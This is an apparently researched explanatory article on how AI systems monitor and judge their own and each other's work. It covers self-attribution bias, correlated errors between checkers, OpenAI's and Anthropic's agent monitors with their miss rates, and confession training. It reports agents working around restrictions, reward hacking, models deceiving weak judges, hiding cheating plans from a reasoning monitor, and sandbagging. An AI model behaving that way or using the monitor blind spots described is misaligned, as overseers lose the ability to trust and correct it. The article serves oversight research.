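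More reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of code and found no consistent change. The bias sometimes weakened with longer reasoning, but they suspect this was because the conversation no longer closely matched what the model had originally generated. Pombal and colleagues found that extra reasoning made GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more accurate on the text requirements but did not reduce their self-preference.

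### Why tests on fixed examples look too good

Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of actions because they can label them once and reuse them for every new model. But another model or a person produced most of those actions, so the tests may barely show self-attribution bias. On patches by another model, the same-turn and previous-turn formats both had an AUROC of 0.99. A developer who saw only this result would conclude that these formats worked as well as a fresh conversation.

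The developer could then set the wrong threshold. Suppose faulty patches in the fixed collection rarely score above 6, so the developer lets an agent merge any patch it rates 7 or higher. If the agent rates its own faulty patches two points higher, many of them will pass. A test of a self-monitor therefore has to include work the same model has just produced, in the format the developer plans to use.

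### Innocent explanations and a simple remedy

AI safety researchers worry that a model with hidden goals might deliberately approve harmful actions by copies of itself. Khullar and colleagues think this is very unlikely to explain their results, which came from models that show little sign of such scheming. But the effect on oversight is similar, since the monitor lets through an action it would otherwise flag. A model without hidden goals can still be a lenient monitor of itself, so leniency is not strong evidence that a model has hidden goals.

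The cause of the bias is still unknown. Khullar and colleagues compare it to the human habit of defending a decision after making it, and suggest that training models to act as consistent agents may distort their judgments. A commenter on the research thought models might be imitating this habit from human writing. Another asked whether the cause was the work appearing twice in the conversation or the process that led up to it. Repetition alone is probably not the cause, since it should have raised the ratings of other models' patches just as much. The process cannot be the whole cause either, because the bias remained when the researchers removed the reasoning that had produced the work.

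Developers can avoid most of the problem without knowing its cause. Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the action and the record of what led to it into a new conversation, and asking the model to rate the action there. A follow-up question in the original conversation is easier to set up and costs less because the system can reuse computation it has already done. The saving is probably not worth it when the check decides whether an unsafe patch goes into a product.

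The evidence for this remedy comes from short, simple tasks. Khullar and colleagues did not test long sessions, in which an agent may take hundreds of steps and work from summaries of what it did earlier. A fresh conversation also does little about self-preference. In Pombal and colleagues' code tests, GPT-5 received each program in a new prompt as material to assess, but was still 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models.

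## Does a second copy or a related model make a better checker?

A model that checks its own work in a new conversation still has the training that led to its mistakes. A second checker helps only when it catches faults that the first one misses, so its value depends on which faults it misses as well as how many.

### How often both checkers miss

If one checker misses a share $m_1$ of the faults and another misses a share $m_2$, then

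$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \text{covariance}$$

The product is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The covariance is the extra overlap from correlated errors, which two checkers make on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write it as

$$\text{covariance} = \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

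where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two checkers' misses. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both checkers miss exactly the same faults.

Suppose each checker misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1% of faults, so the second checker catches 90% of what the first one missed. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the covariance adds 0.5 × 0.09, or 4.5 percentage points. Both then miss 5.5% of faults, and the second checker catches only 45% of what the first one missed.

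A checker that misses more faults can therefore be the better choice for a second check. One that misses 30% of faults independently of the first would leave only 3% undetected by both. This advantage disappears once the correlation between the two checkers' misses reaches only about 0.18. The calculation assumes that a flag from either checker stops the work, so the developer has to deal with the false alarms from both.

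### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority result. The Airbus A310 used a simpler form, with two programs controlling its wing flaps and slats. If their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected. The expected gain in reliability depended on the programs failing independently.

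Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

The programs were very reliable, and 23 of the 27 gave the right result in more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

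Shared education does not explain this well, because the common faults involved programs from both universities. Some of these faults came from gaps in the students' understanding of geometry. For instance, more than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts.

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and that ordinary testing might remove unusual faults more easily than common ones. If so, the faults that remain after testing are the ones a second checker is most likely to share.

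The experiment used one fairly small program and mostly inexperienced programmers. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing the work. The original paper concluded only that extra versions may add less reliability than the independence calculation implies, not that they are useless.

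In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. In the million-test run, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115.

Programs written by different models or in different languages often had the same fault. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many agents made the same geometrical mistake. When they needed the smallest circle containing three points, they used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

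Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and two better programs could usually outvote it. Without that program, the single-program average would have been about 173. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, probably because two programs shared the circle mistake and outvoted the third.

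### How alike language models' mistakes are

Models from different companies learn from overlapping text, so they may share mistakes even if no company has copied another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. In a collection of 71 models, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In another collection, with 349 models and questions with more options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

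Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models. In the collection of 71 models, having the same developer raised the rate of agreement by about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5.

These shared mistakes can mislead a developer who uses one model to mark another's answers. If both choose the same wrong option, the judge marks it as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. The judges understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong when it would have got the question wrong itself.

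Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of similarity called CAPA that allows for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so CAPA asks how far their agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy. The full measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option, but it also works with single answers. For example, two independent models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their CAPA is about 0.42. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than expected by chance,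 and the maximum is 1.

Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of a Llama model's. But on a multiple-choice version with an answer key, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions did not seem to explain much of this trend. The study could not establish the cause, and it covered only multiple-choice tests.

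If the trend holds, developers will find it hard to choose a monitor, because a strong one is better at recognising subtle faults but may also share more of them with the strong agent it watches.

### What the 2026 studies add

Recent research suggests that using several companies' models removes only part of the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts a panel of $k$ judges into the equivalent number of independent ones:

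$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

where $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation. For this panel the result is 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above about 2.6.

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation.

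In this study, an error meant disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so the models may have shared a reasonable minority reading. But even where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent people, although this estimate comes from pooled answers and not from tracking individuals.

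*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

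Correlations between pairs can also hide how often a larger group fails together. For example, suppose three checkers face four equally likely cases, each containing a fault. In one case all three miss the fault, and in each of the others a different checker misses it alone. Any two checkers look independent, because each misses half the time and both miss together a quarter of the time. But all three also miss together a quarter of the time, twice the one-eighth expected if all three were independent.

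Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a similar pattern in real models. All 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 competition maths problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail 2.3% of the problems. The count is small, and because a program marked the answers, an error in the answer key would also look like a failure shared by every model.

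Lower correlation does not guarantee fewer shared misses, because the second model may be less accurate. Gorbett and colleagues paired 15 open models and measured how often both accepted the same false claim. They used two methods to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one method, choosing a partner from another family reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared misses fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, the correlation also fell, but shared misses rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The shared-miss rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same family.

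### OpenAI's review of its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it used its own models to monitor the coding agents its staff use. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the whole conversation, including everything the agent saw, its actions and its written reasoning. It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and the rest came mainly from unusual or local set-ups.

The system passed more serious cases to people for review within 30 minutes. That is fast enough to investigate and repair damage, but too slow to stop a command that takes seconds. The cases it found included agents working around restrictions to finish a task and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had not yet detected any real cases of sabotage or scheming.

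One critic objected that OpenAI was using its latest AI to watch itself. If the model began to scheme, the monitor might recognise what a copy was doing and choose not to report it. A more capable monitor would not necessarily fix this failure to report. A researcher who worked on the system agreed that OpenAI needed to watch for collusion, but thought the strongest models were still the best monitors for now. The main problem so far was agents' excessive focus on completing the task, or seeming to. OpenAI also used several monitors, including older models, to read each session.

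That is a reasonable case for using a strong monitor against overeager agents, and the older models add some variety. But every monitor mentioned came from OpenAI, so the arrangement did little to address blind spots that the company's models share.

A second objection concerned how OpenAI had assessed the monitor. The monitor had flagged every problem that employees had reported independently, plus others they had not reported. The critic called employee reports a low bar and asked how OpenAI was testing the monitor against attempts to avoid detection.

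The comparison shows that the monitor catches the misbehaviour that employees report. It doesn't show that the monitor misses very little, because the reports aren't a random sample of all the agents' misbehaviour. Employees mostly report what they happen to notice, which is probably the more obvious behaviour. Suppose agents misbehave 100 times and employees report the 20 most blatant cases. A monitor that catches those 20 and 10 others would catch everything employees reported but only 30% of all the misbehaviour.

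The OpenAI researcher replied that a model would first have to think of a way to avoid detection, and that the monitor should see it doing so because the agents' written reasoning seemed easy to monitor and hard for them to control. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* supports this, reporting that in OpenAI's tests GPT-5.4 Thinking managed to control its written reasoning only 0.3% of the time when that reasoning was 10,000 characters long. The researcher also said that testing the monitor against deliberate attacks was now a high priority.

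This reply is fairly convincing about deliberate evasion in the near term, but less so about shared mistakes. If an agent wrongly treats an action as harmless, it will not write down any bad intention, and a monitor that makes the same mistake will have no reason to flag the action.

### The approval check in Claude Code

Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code, its coding agent, checks actions before they run. Claude Code originally asked users to approve commands and file changes, and they accepted 93% of the requests. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described a classifier that could make these decisions instead. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a user who also chose Sonnet 4.6 as the agent had one copy of the model deciding whether to approve another copy's actions.

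The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds everything else the agent writes, including its reasons, so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also withholds tool results, such as web pages, because they may contain hostile instructions. A separate check screens those results before the agent reads them.

Withholding some material from the classifier means that it and the agent work from partly different information, even when both models have the same origin. Without that material, the classifier sometimes cannot tell where the agent got a detail, such as the name of a job it is trying to delete. But in Anthropic's tests, including the material made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions.

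The check has two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about the actions that the first stage flagged and can clear them. Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

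On 10,000 ordinary actions, the second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40. But it cannot catch harmful actions that the first stage allowed, and it wrongly clears some that the first stage flagged, so the miss rate rises. The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions. The true rate for such actions could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For instance, it might treat a request to tidy up code as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test using deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the system let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission.

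### How the classifier compares with people

In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of them.

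In the published counts, the classifier missed 116 commands. The testers also missed 110 of those, compared with about 100 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's. That is a correlation of roughly 0.09, which is very low. Yet adding a person to the classifier would have caught only 6 of the 116, because people who approve nearly everything add little even when their mistakes are independent.

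These testers were not protecting their own projects, so they may have been less careful than working developers. They also got worse with repetition, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. A person who sees a few serious cases, as at OpenAI, may do much better than one who must approve every command. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

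Apollo Research, an AI safety company in the United Kingdom, also helped improve the classifier by giving Anthropic examples of attacks it had missed. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic. Across the shared and withheld attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. An outsider can therefore help improve a developer's monitor by finding attacks it misses, without having to read every action.

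### Which second checker to add

The table compares five options for checking an agent's work. The entries on blind spots are judgments based on the evidence so far, because no study has compared all five on the same work.

| Second checker | Cost | Blind spots in common with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy of the same model | One more session | Most gaps in knowledge and misreadings of the task |
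| Weaker model from the same developer | Often low | Many, and it will miss more difficult faults |
| Another developer's model | Another session, and an outside company may see confidential work | Somewhat fewer, but still many |
| Non-AI test | Low to run, but someone has to write it | Few if the agent did not write the test |
| Person | High, and slow | Probably fewer, but attention fades |

A fresh copy is a good first step because it is easy to set up and avoids most self-attribution bias. A weaker model is most useful as an addition, since it may be cheap enough to check everything. However, older models are not always cheaper, as GPT-4 cost more to use than GPT-5. A small model may also have learned from a larger one's outputs and inherited some of its faults.

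If a developer can add only one more AI checker, a strong model from another company is probably the best choice. Errors are usually a little less correlated between model families, and using another company's model also reduces the family bias described in the previous section. But the improvement may be small, and a much less accurate model could make the pair worse. Where a non-AI test can settle the question, it is usually better than either kind of AI checker.

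Developers can measure the overlap by collecting faults from their own agents, running both checkers on them and counting the faults that both miss. This requires knowing which cases are faulty, and nobody knows that for most of an agent's daily work.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial solution. They ask two models about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, which can be detected without the right answer. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true claim. The method detects those 6. It misses the other 4, where both models accept only the false claim, because it can't distinguish this from both accepting only the true one.

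## Can a model be trained to supervise and report on itself?

The model checkers discussed so far judge finished work. Developers also use models' judgments in training. A mistake there can do more damage than a monitor missing a fault once, because rewarding a fault during training makes the model more likely to repeat it.

This kind of training usually uses reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, a judge scores it, and training adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more common. The scores used to depend on large numbers of human ratings, which are slow and expensive to collect, so developers have handed much of the judging to models.

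### From critique to reward

In *Constitutional AI*, an influential early example from Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to make a chatbot harmless without asking people to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and had models apply them. Before relying on the models' judgments, they tested the models on 438 pairs of answers where they already knew which answer was better. Larger models chose more accurately, and reasoning step by step improved their accuracy.

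The training began with critique and revision:

1. The researchers gave a model trained only to be helpful a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi.
2. The model criticised its answer in the light of a randomly chosen principle and then rewrote it. It did this four times for each prompt, with a new principle each time.
3. The researchers trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

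Reinforcement learning came next. The new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate feedback model chose the less harmful one according to a principle. The researchers trained a preference model on 182,831 of these choices and 135,296 human choices about helpfulness. The preference model predicts how much a judge would like an answer, and its predictions served as the reward.

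The resulting models hardly ever evaded sensitive questions, and human raters found them less harmful than models trained on human labels for harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and large models revised their answers almost as well without them.

With too much training, the models became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to harmful prompts. The preference model evidently scored such phrases highly, so the training produced more of them. Bai and colleagues got better results by rewording the principles and using many instead of one. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, they also kept its recorded confidence between 40% and 60%, which limited the effect of any single verdict.

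In Constitutional AI, the preference model stays fixed while the chatbot learns. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model to both write and score answers, so the judge changed during training too. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. For each new prompt, the model then wrote four answers and scored each out of five. The researchers trained the model to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one, then repeated the process with the improved model.

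The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% before this training to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. However, GPT-4 judged the answers, so these figures mainly show that another model rated them higher. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues think the method mostly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge.

By 2025, leading models were judging their own work as part of their training. The Chinese company Moonshot trained its model Kimi K2 partly on tasks that a program or answer key could check. For open-ended tasks such as creative writing, K2 compared pairs of its own answers using written rubrics. These included rules against flattery and self-promotion. For instance, an answer could not begin by complimenting the user or explain why it was a good answer. Moonshot also kept updating K2's judgement with results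 from the checkable tasks.

Moonshot acknowledged that because these rules discouraged phrases such as "I might be wrong", K2 may sometimes sound more certain than it should. This weakens self-oversight because users get less warning of the model's mistakes.

### When the writer and the judge drift together

A judge can be right about most answers and still reward mostly bad ones. If 10 of a model's 1,000 answers are good, a judge that approves 90% of the good answers and 5% of the bad ones will reward 9 good answers and about 50 bad ones. Training on these verdicts would teach the model to produce more bad answers of the kind the judge approves. Researchers call this reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

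The danger is greater when the writer and the judge are the same model, because they are likely to share misunderstandings. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a model scored each essay out of ten and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. After five rounds, the researchers compared the model's scores with those of human readers. The readers all had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject. They used the same rubric and never saw two versions of the same essay.

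When GPT-3.5 both edited and judged the essays, the judge's scores started close to the readers' scores and then rose well above them. The readers thought the last round of editing made the essays worse. They agreed with the judge only that grammar and punctuation kept improving. Their scores for depth, detail and style levelled off after one round or fell in later ones.

This experiment involved no training. The drift came largely from the conversation that the writer and judge shared. A third copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without the earlier rounds, gave scores close to those of the human readers. When the writer and judge saw different amounts of the history, the gap between the judge's scores and the readers' scores was no longer statistically significant, although 23 essays per condition may be too few to detect a modest gap. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and its later essays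 did improve according to the readers.

Starting a fresh conversation is therefore a useful precaution here, as it was against self-attribution bias. But it probably helps less once a model has trained on its own verdicts, because the drift is then in the weights, which every copy shares.

### A verifier that another verifier checks

The Chinese company DeepSeek used self-judgement successfully in mathematics. A proof can reach a true conclusion through faulty steps, so rewarding correct final answers doesn't teach a model to write good proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead trained a verifier, a model that looks for flaws in a proof and scores it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it is sound but has small errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its scores were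 to theirs.

A verifier could still give a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws it cited. So mathematicians also rated the verifier's written analyses, and the researchers used those ratings to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the alleged flaws exist and justify the score. After the researchers added the meta-verifier's ratings to the verifier's reward, the average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The meta-verifier itself assigned those scores, so they are weak evidence on their own.

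Next, the researchers trained a model to write proofs. At first, it tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. They responded by making it assess each proof it wrote, and rewarding it for both the proof and the assessment. Provided the answer is in the right format, the reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the model gives itself, and $m$ is the meta-verifier's rating of the model's analysis. The table shows the reward when $m$ is 1, its highest value.

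| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that has written a bad proof gets more reward for admitting it than for claiming success. It has no reason to fail on purpose, because a good proof gets much more reward than an honest admission. Its best strategy is to find and repair flaws before submitting the proof.

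As the proofs improved, their flaws became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new examples to learn from. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling by running the verifier many times on each proof and having the meta-verifier check every alleged flaw. A proof received the lowest score that any analysis gave it, provided enough of the analyses giving that score passed the check. If no analysis found a genuine flaw, the proof received a 1. The system discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced all human labels, and in spot checks they agreed well with experts' judgments.

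The final model both wrote and checked its proofs, working on up to 64 at a time and checking each one 64 times. Mathematicians then graded its best attempts. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120; the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 checks, and when a proof fell short, the model could usually identify the real flaw. These results are better evidence than the quality scores because the grades came from people outside the self-checking process.

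### What anchors the loop

The writer and verifier in DeepSeek's system had nearly the same origin, since each round of training started one from a version of the other. The system seems to have avoided the drift in Pan and colleagues' essays because human experts supplied the first labels and checked the later ones, and because mathematics suits this kind of checking. A gap in a proof may be hard to find, but once the verifier has pointed to it, a second check can establish whether it is there. There is no comparable check for whether an essay has become duller.

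An anchor works best when the model cannot influence it. *SkillCoach* (2026) describes a system that revises its own rubrics for judging agents. Part of the score comes directly from the output of software tests, which the judging models cannot change. A program rejects any new rubric that lowers this part of the score.

Kimi K2's anchor for open-ended work is less direct, because Moonshot is relying on the judge's improvement on checkable tasks to make it better at judging creative writing too. That may happen, but the judge in Pan and colleagues' experiment agreed with people about punctuation and still misjudged style, so its accuracy on the more rule-bound part of the task did not carry over to the rest.

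### Rewarding a model for confessing

Training can also teach a model to report what is wrong with its answer while leaving the answer as it is. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answered, a system message prompted it to write a separate report, called a "confession". The confession had to list the instructions that the answer should have followed, whether it had followed each one, and any uncertain judgement calls. A reward model scored the confession only for honesty, and the score had no effect on the reward for the answer.

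In one example, a user asked for a letter from a chef in which the sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model could not count reliably, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whether or not the numbers were right. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI tested the method on tasks designed to provoke cheating, scheming, made-up facts and broken instructions. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. This figure seems to count all the runs, including those where the model behaved well, so the share of violations left unconfessed would be higher. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half the runs, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

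Almost all the failures to confess came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Confession training therefore seems to increase how often a model reports its mistakes much more than how often it detects them. A small independent reproduction with a model of about 8 billion weights also found that honest confessions depended heavily on how well the model could check its own work.

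### Why honesty can be the easier strategy

A reward model that scores confessions can be fooled, just like one that scores answers. OpenAI tested this by training the model with a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to deceive the judge about its answers, for example by giving false word counts, so its apparent accuracy rose while its true accuracy fell. This was the same kind of drift as in the essay experiment, but here training produced it. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, but these became more honest, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all its violations.

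Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, use an example to explain why a model might cheat on a task but confess honestly. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a cheat. Cheating earns more reward on average. But once the model has cheated, it can easily show how it did so. If a denial fools the judge 50% of the time and the judge accepts an honest confession more often than that, confessing honestly is the better strategy. The judge's job is also easier, because it can check one specific admission instead of searching the whole answer for faults.

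The argument is weaker for subtle misconduct. One critic imagined a case in which the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing some tampering, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it wrong. Training would then favour a model that mentions a few trivial faults and leaves out the tampering. A researcher on the project replied that the team was exploring judges with more computing power than the model, and heavy penalties for omitting any tampering. These changes should help when the judge can recognise the problem, but the worst omissions may still be the hardest to find.

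Barak and colleagues later compared a model's confessions before and after a newer version of the training. The training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because even before it the model rarely confessed to things it had not done. When the model had misbehaved, the training made it much more likely to clearly admit breaking a rule instead of saying it was unsure.

Results appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly. In the test, the model was told that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the cases that counted as failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues regard these cases as borderline. But the motive is probably what matters most to an overseer, because without it, an admission of wrong answers looks like a lack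 of ability.

An alternative to confessions is to read the model's written reasoning. On tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitor that read the confessions often did worse than one that read the reasoning, although confessions helped in some cases. Reasoning may also reveal a problem that nobody had anticipated, whereas a confession mostly covers what the developer asked about. But confessions still worked when the model produced no written reasoning. Training a model to confess also doesn't require a record of what it did wrong, so OpenAI could in principle add confessions to all its reinforcement learning.

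### Why a confession must not cost more than silence

Economists had already studied how to get people to report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to a standard model of law enforcement. The inequality discussed earlier compared a polluting firm's cost of disclosure with its expected cost of being caught. Kaplow and Shavell studied the same choice from the perspective of the authority that sets the penalties.

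Suppose the fine for a violation is $1,000 and the authority catches 10% of violators, so those who keep quiet pay $100 on average. Violators who care only about money won't confess if they must still pay $1,000, but they will if they pay slightly less than $100. The violation still costs them almost as much on average as before, so the lower fine hardly weakens the deterrent. Kaplow and Shavell identify two benefits. The authority doesn't have to spend resources on finding people who come forward, and those people face a certain penalty instead of the risk of a large one.

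The same reasoning applies to training. Suppose a cheating answer earns a model 1 point, and the developer detects 10% of cheats and cancels their points. The figures in the table are invented.

| Treatment of confessions | Average reward for hiding the cheat | Average reward for confessing |
|---|---|---|
| Confessing forfeits the point | 0.90 | 0 |
| Confessing costs 0.1 points | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Confessing costs nothing, and an account that the judge accepts as honest earns 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.45 |

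The last row assumes that the judge accepts 90% of true confessions and 40% of false denials. This row resembles OpenAI's method, in which the model keeps the reward for its answer and can get more by telling the truth about that answer.

However, OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. If a developer used confessions to punish bad answers, a large enough punishment would make training favour silence again. A safer response is to fix the task or the judge that rewarded cheating.

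In an experiment that OpenAI described in March 2025, researchers trained a reasoning model on programming tasks while a monitor read its written reasoning, and they penalised the model whenever that reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Undetected cheating still earned a reward, so after enough training the model often still cheated but no longer wrote down its plan, and the monitor missed it.

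This is a strong reason not to train directly against signs of misbehaviour in a model's reasoning. Confessions partly avoid the problem by giving the developer a separate output to train for honesty. But the developer cannot freely use the information from a confession in training without making later confessions less reliable.

### Can models describe their own internal states?

A model that is willing to tell the truth can still give a false report if it doesn't know the truth. Barak and colleagues point out that a confessing model has access to the internal activity that produced its answer, which outside monitors normally don't see. They have not yet measured how much this access improves confessions. Other researchers have tested whether models can report on such activity at all.

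In one common test, researchers plant a "thought" in a model and ask whether it notices anything. They record the model's internal activity while it processes text about a concept, such as writing in capitals, subtract its activity on neutral text, and add the difference to its activity during an unrelated conversation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.1 could sometimes report a planted thought and name the concept. It did so before the concept had affected its text, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own words.

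However, a model can answer "yes" without introspecting. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) repeated the test on small open models and added questions whose answer is obviously no, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. Injecting a concept increased the models' tendency to say yes to these questions as much as to the question about injected thoughts. The apparent introspection was therefore a general bias towards yes. Larger models may not have this problem. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) cites research in which part of the effect disappeared under such scrutiny, but models still passed harder versions of the test that did not rely on yes-or-no answers.

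Models that notice an injected thought may not know what it was, so *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) grades separately whether a model notices the injection and whether it names the right concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 821 concepts on two large open models and concludes that this kind of introspection does not depend on the content of the thought. Its detection rates leave out incoherent answers, which became more common as the injections got stronger. Sensing that something is wrong could still be useful as an alarm, but it would not give an overseer a reliable explanation.

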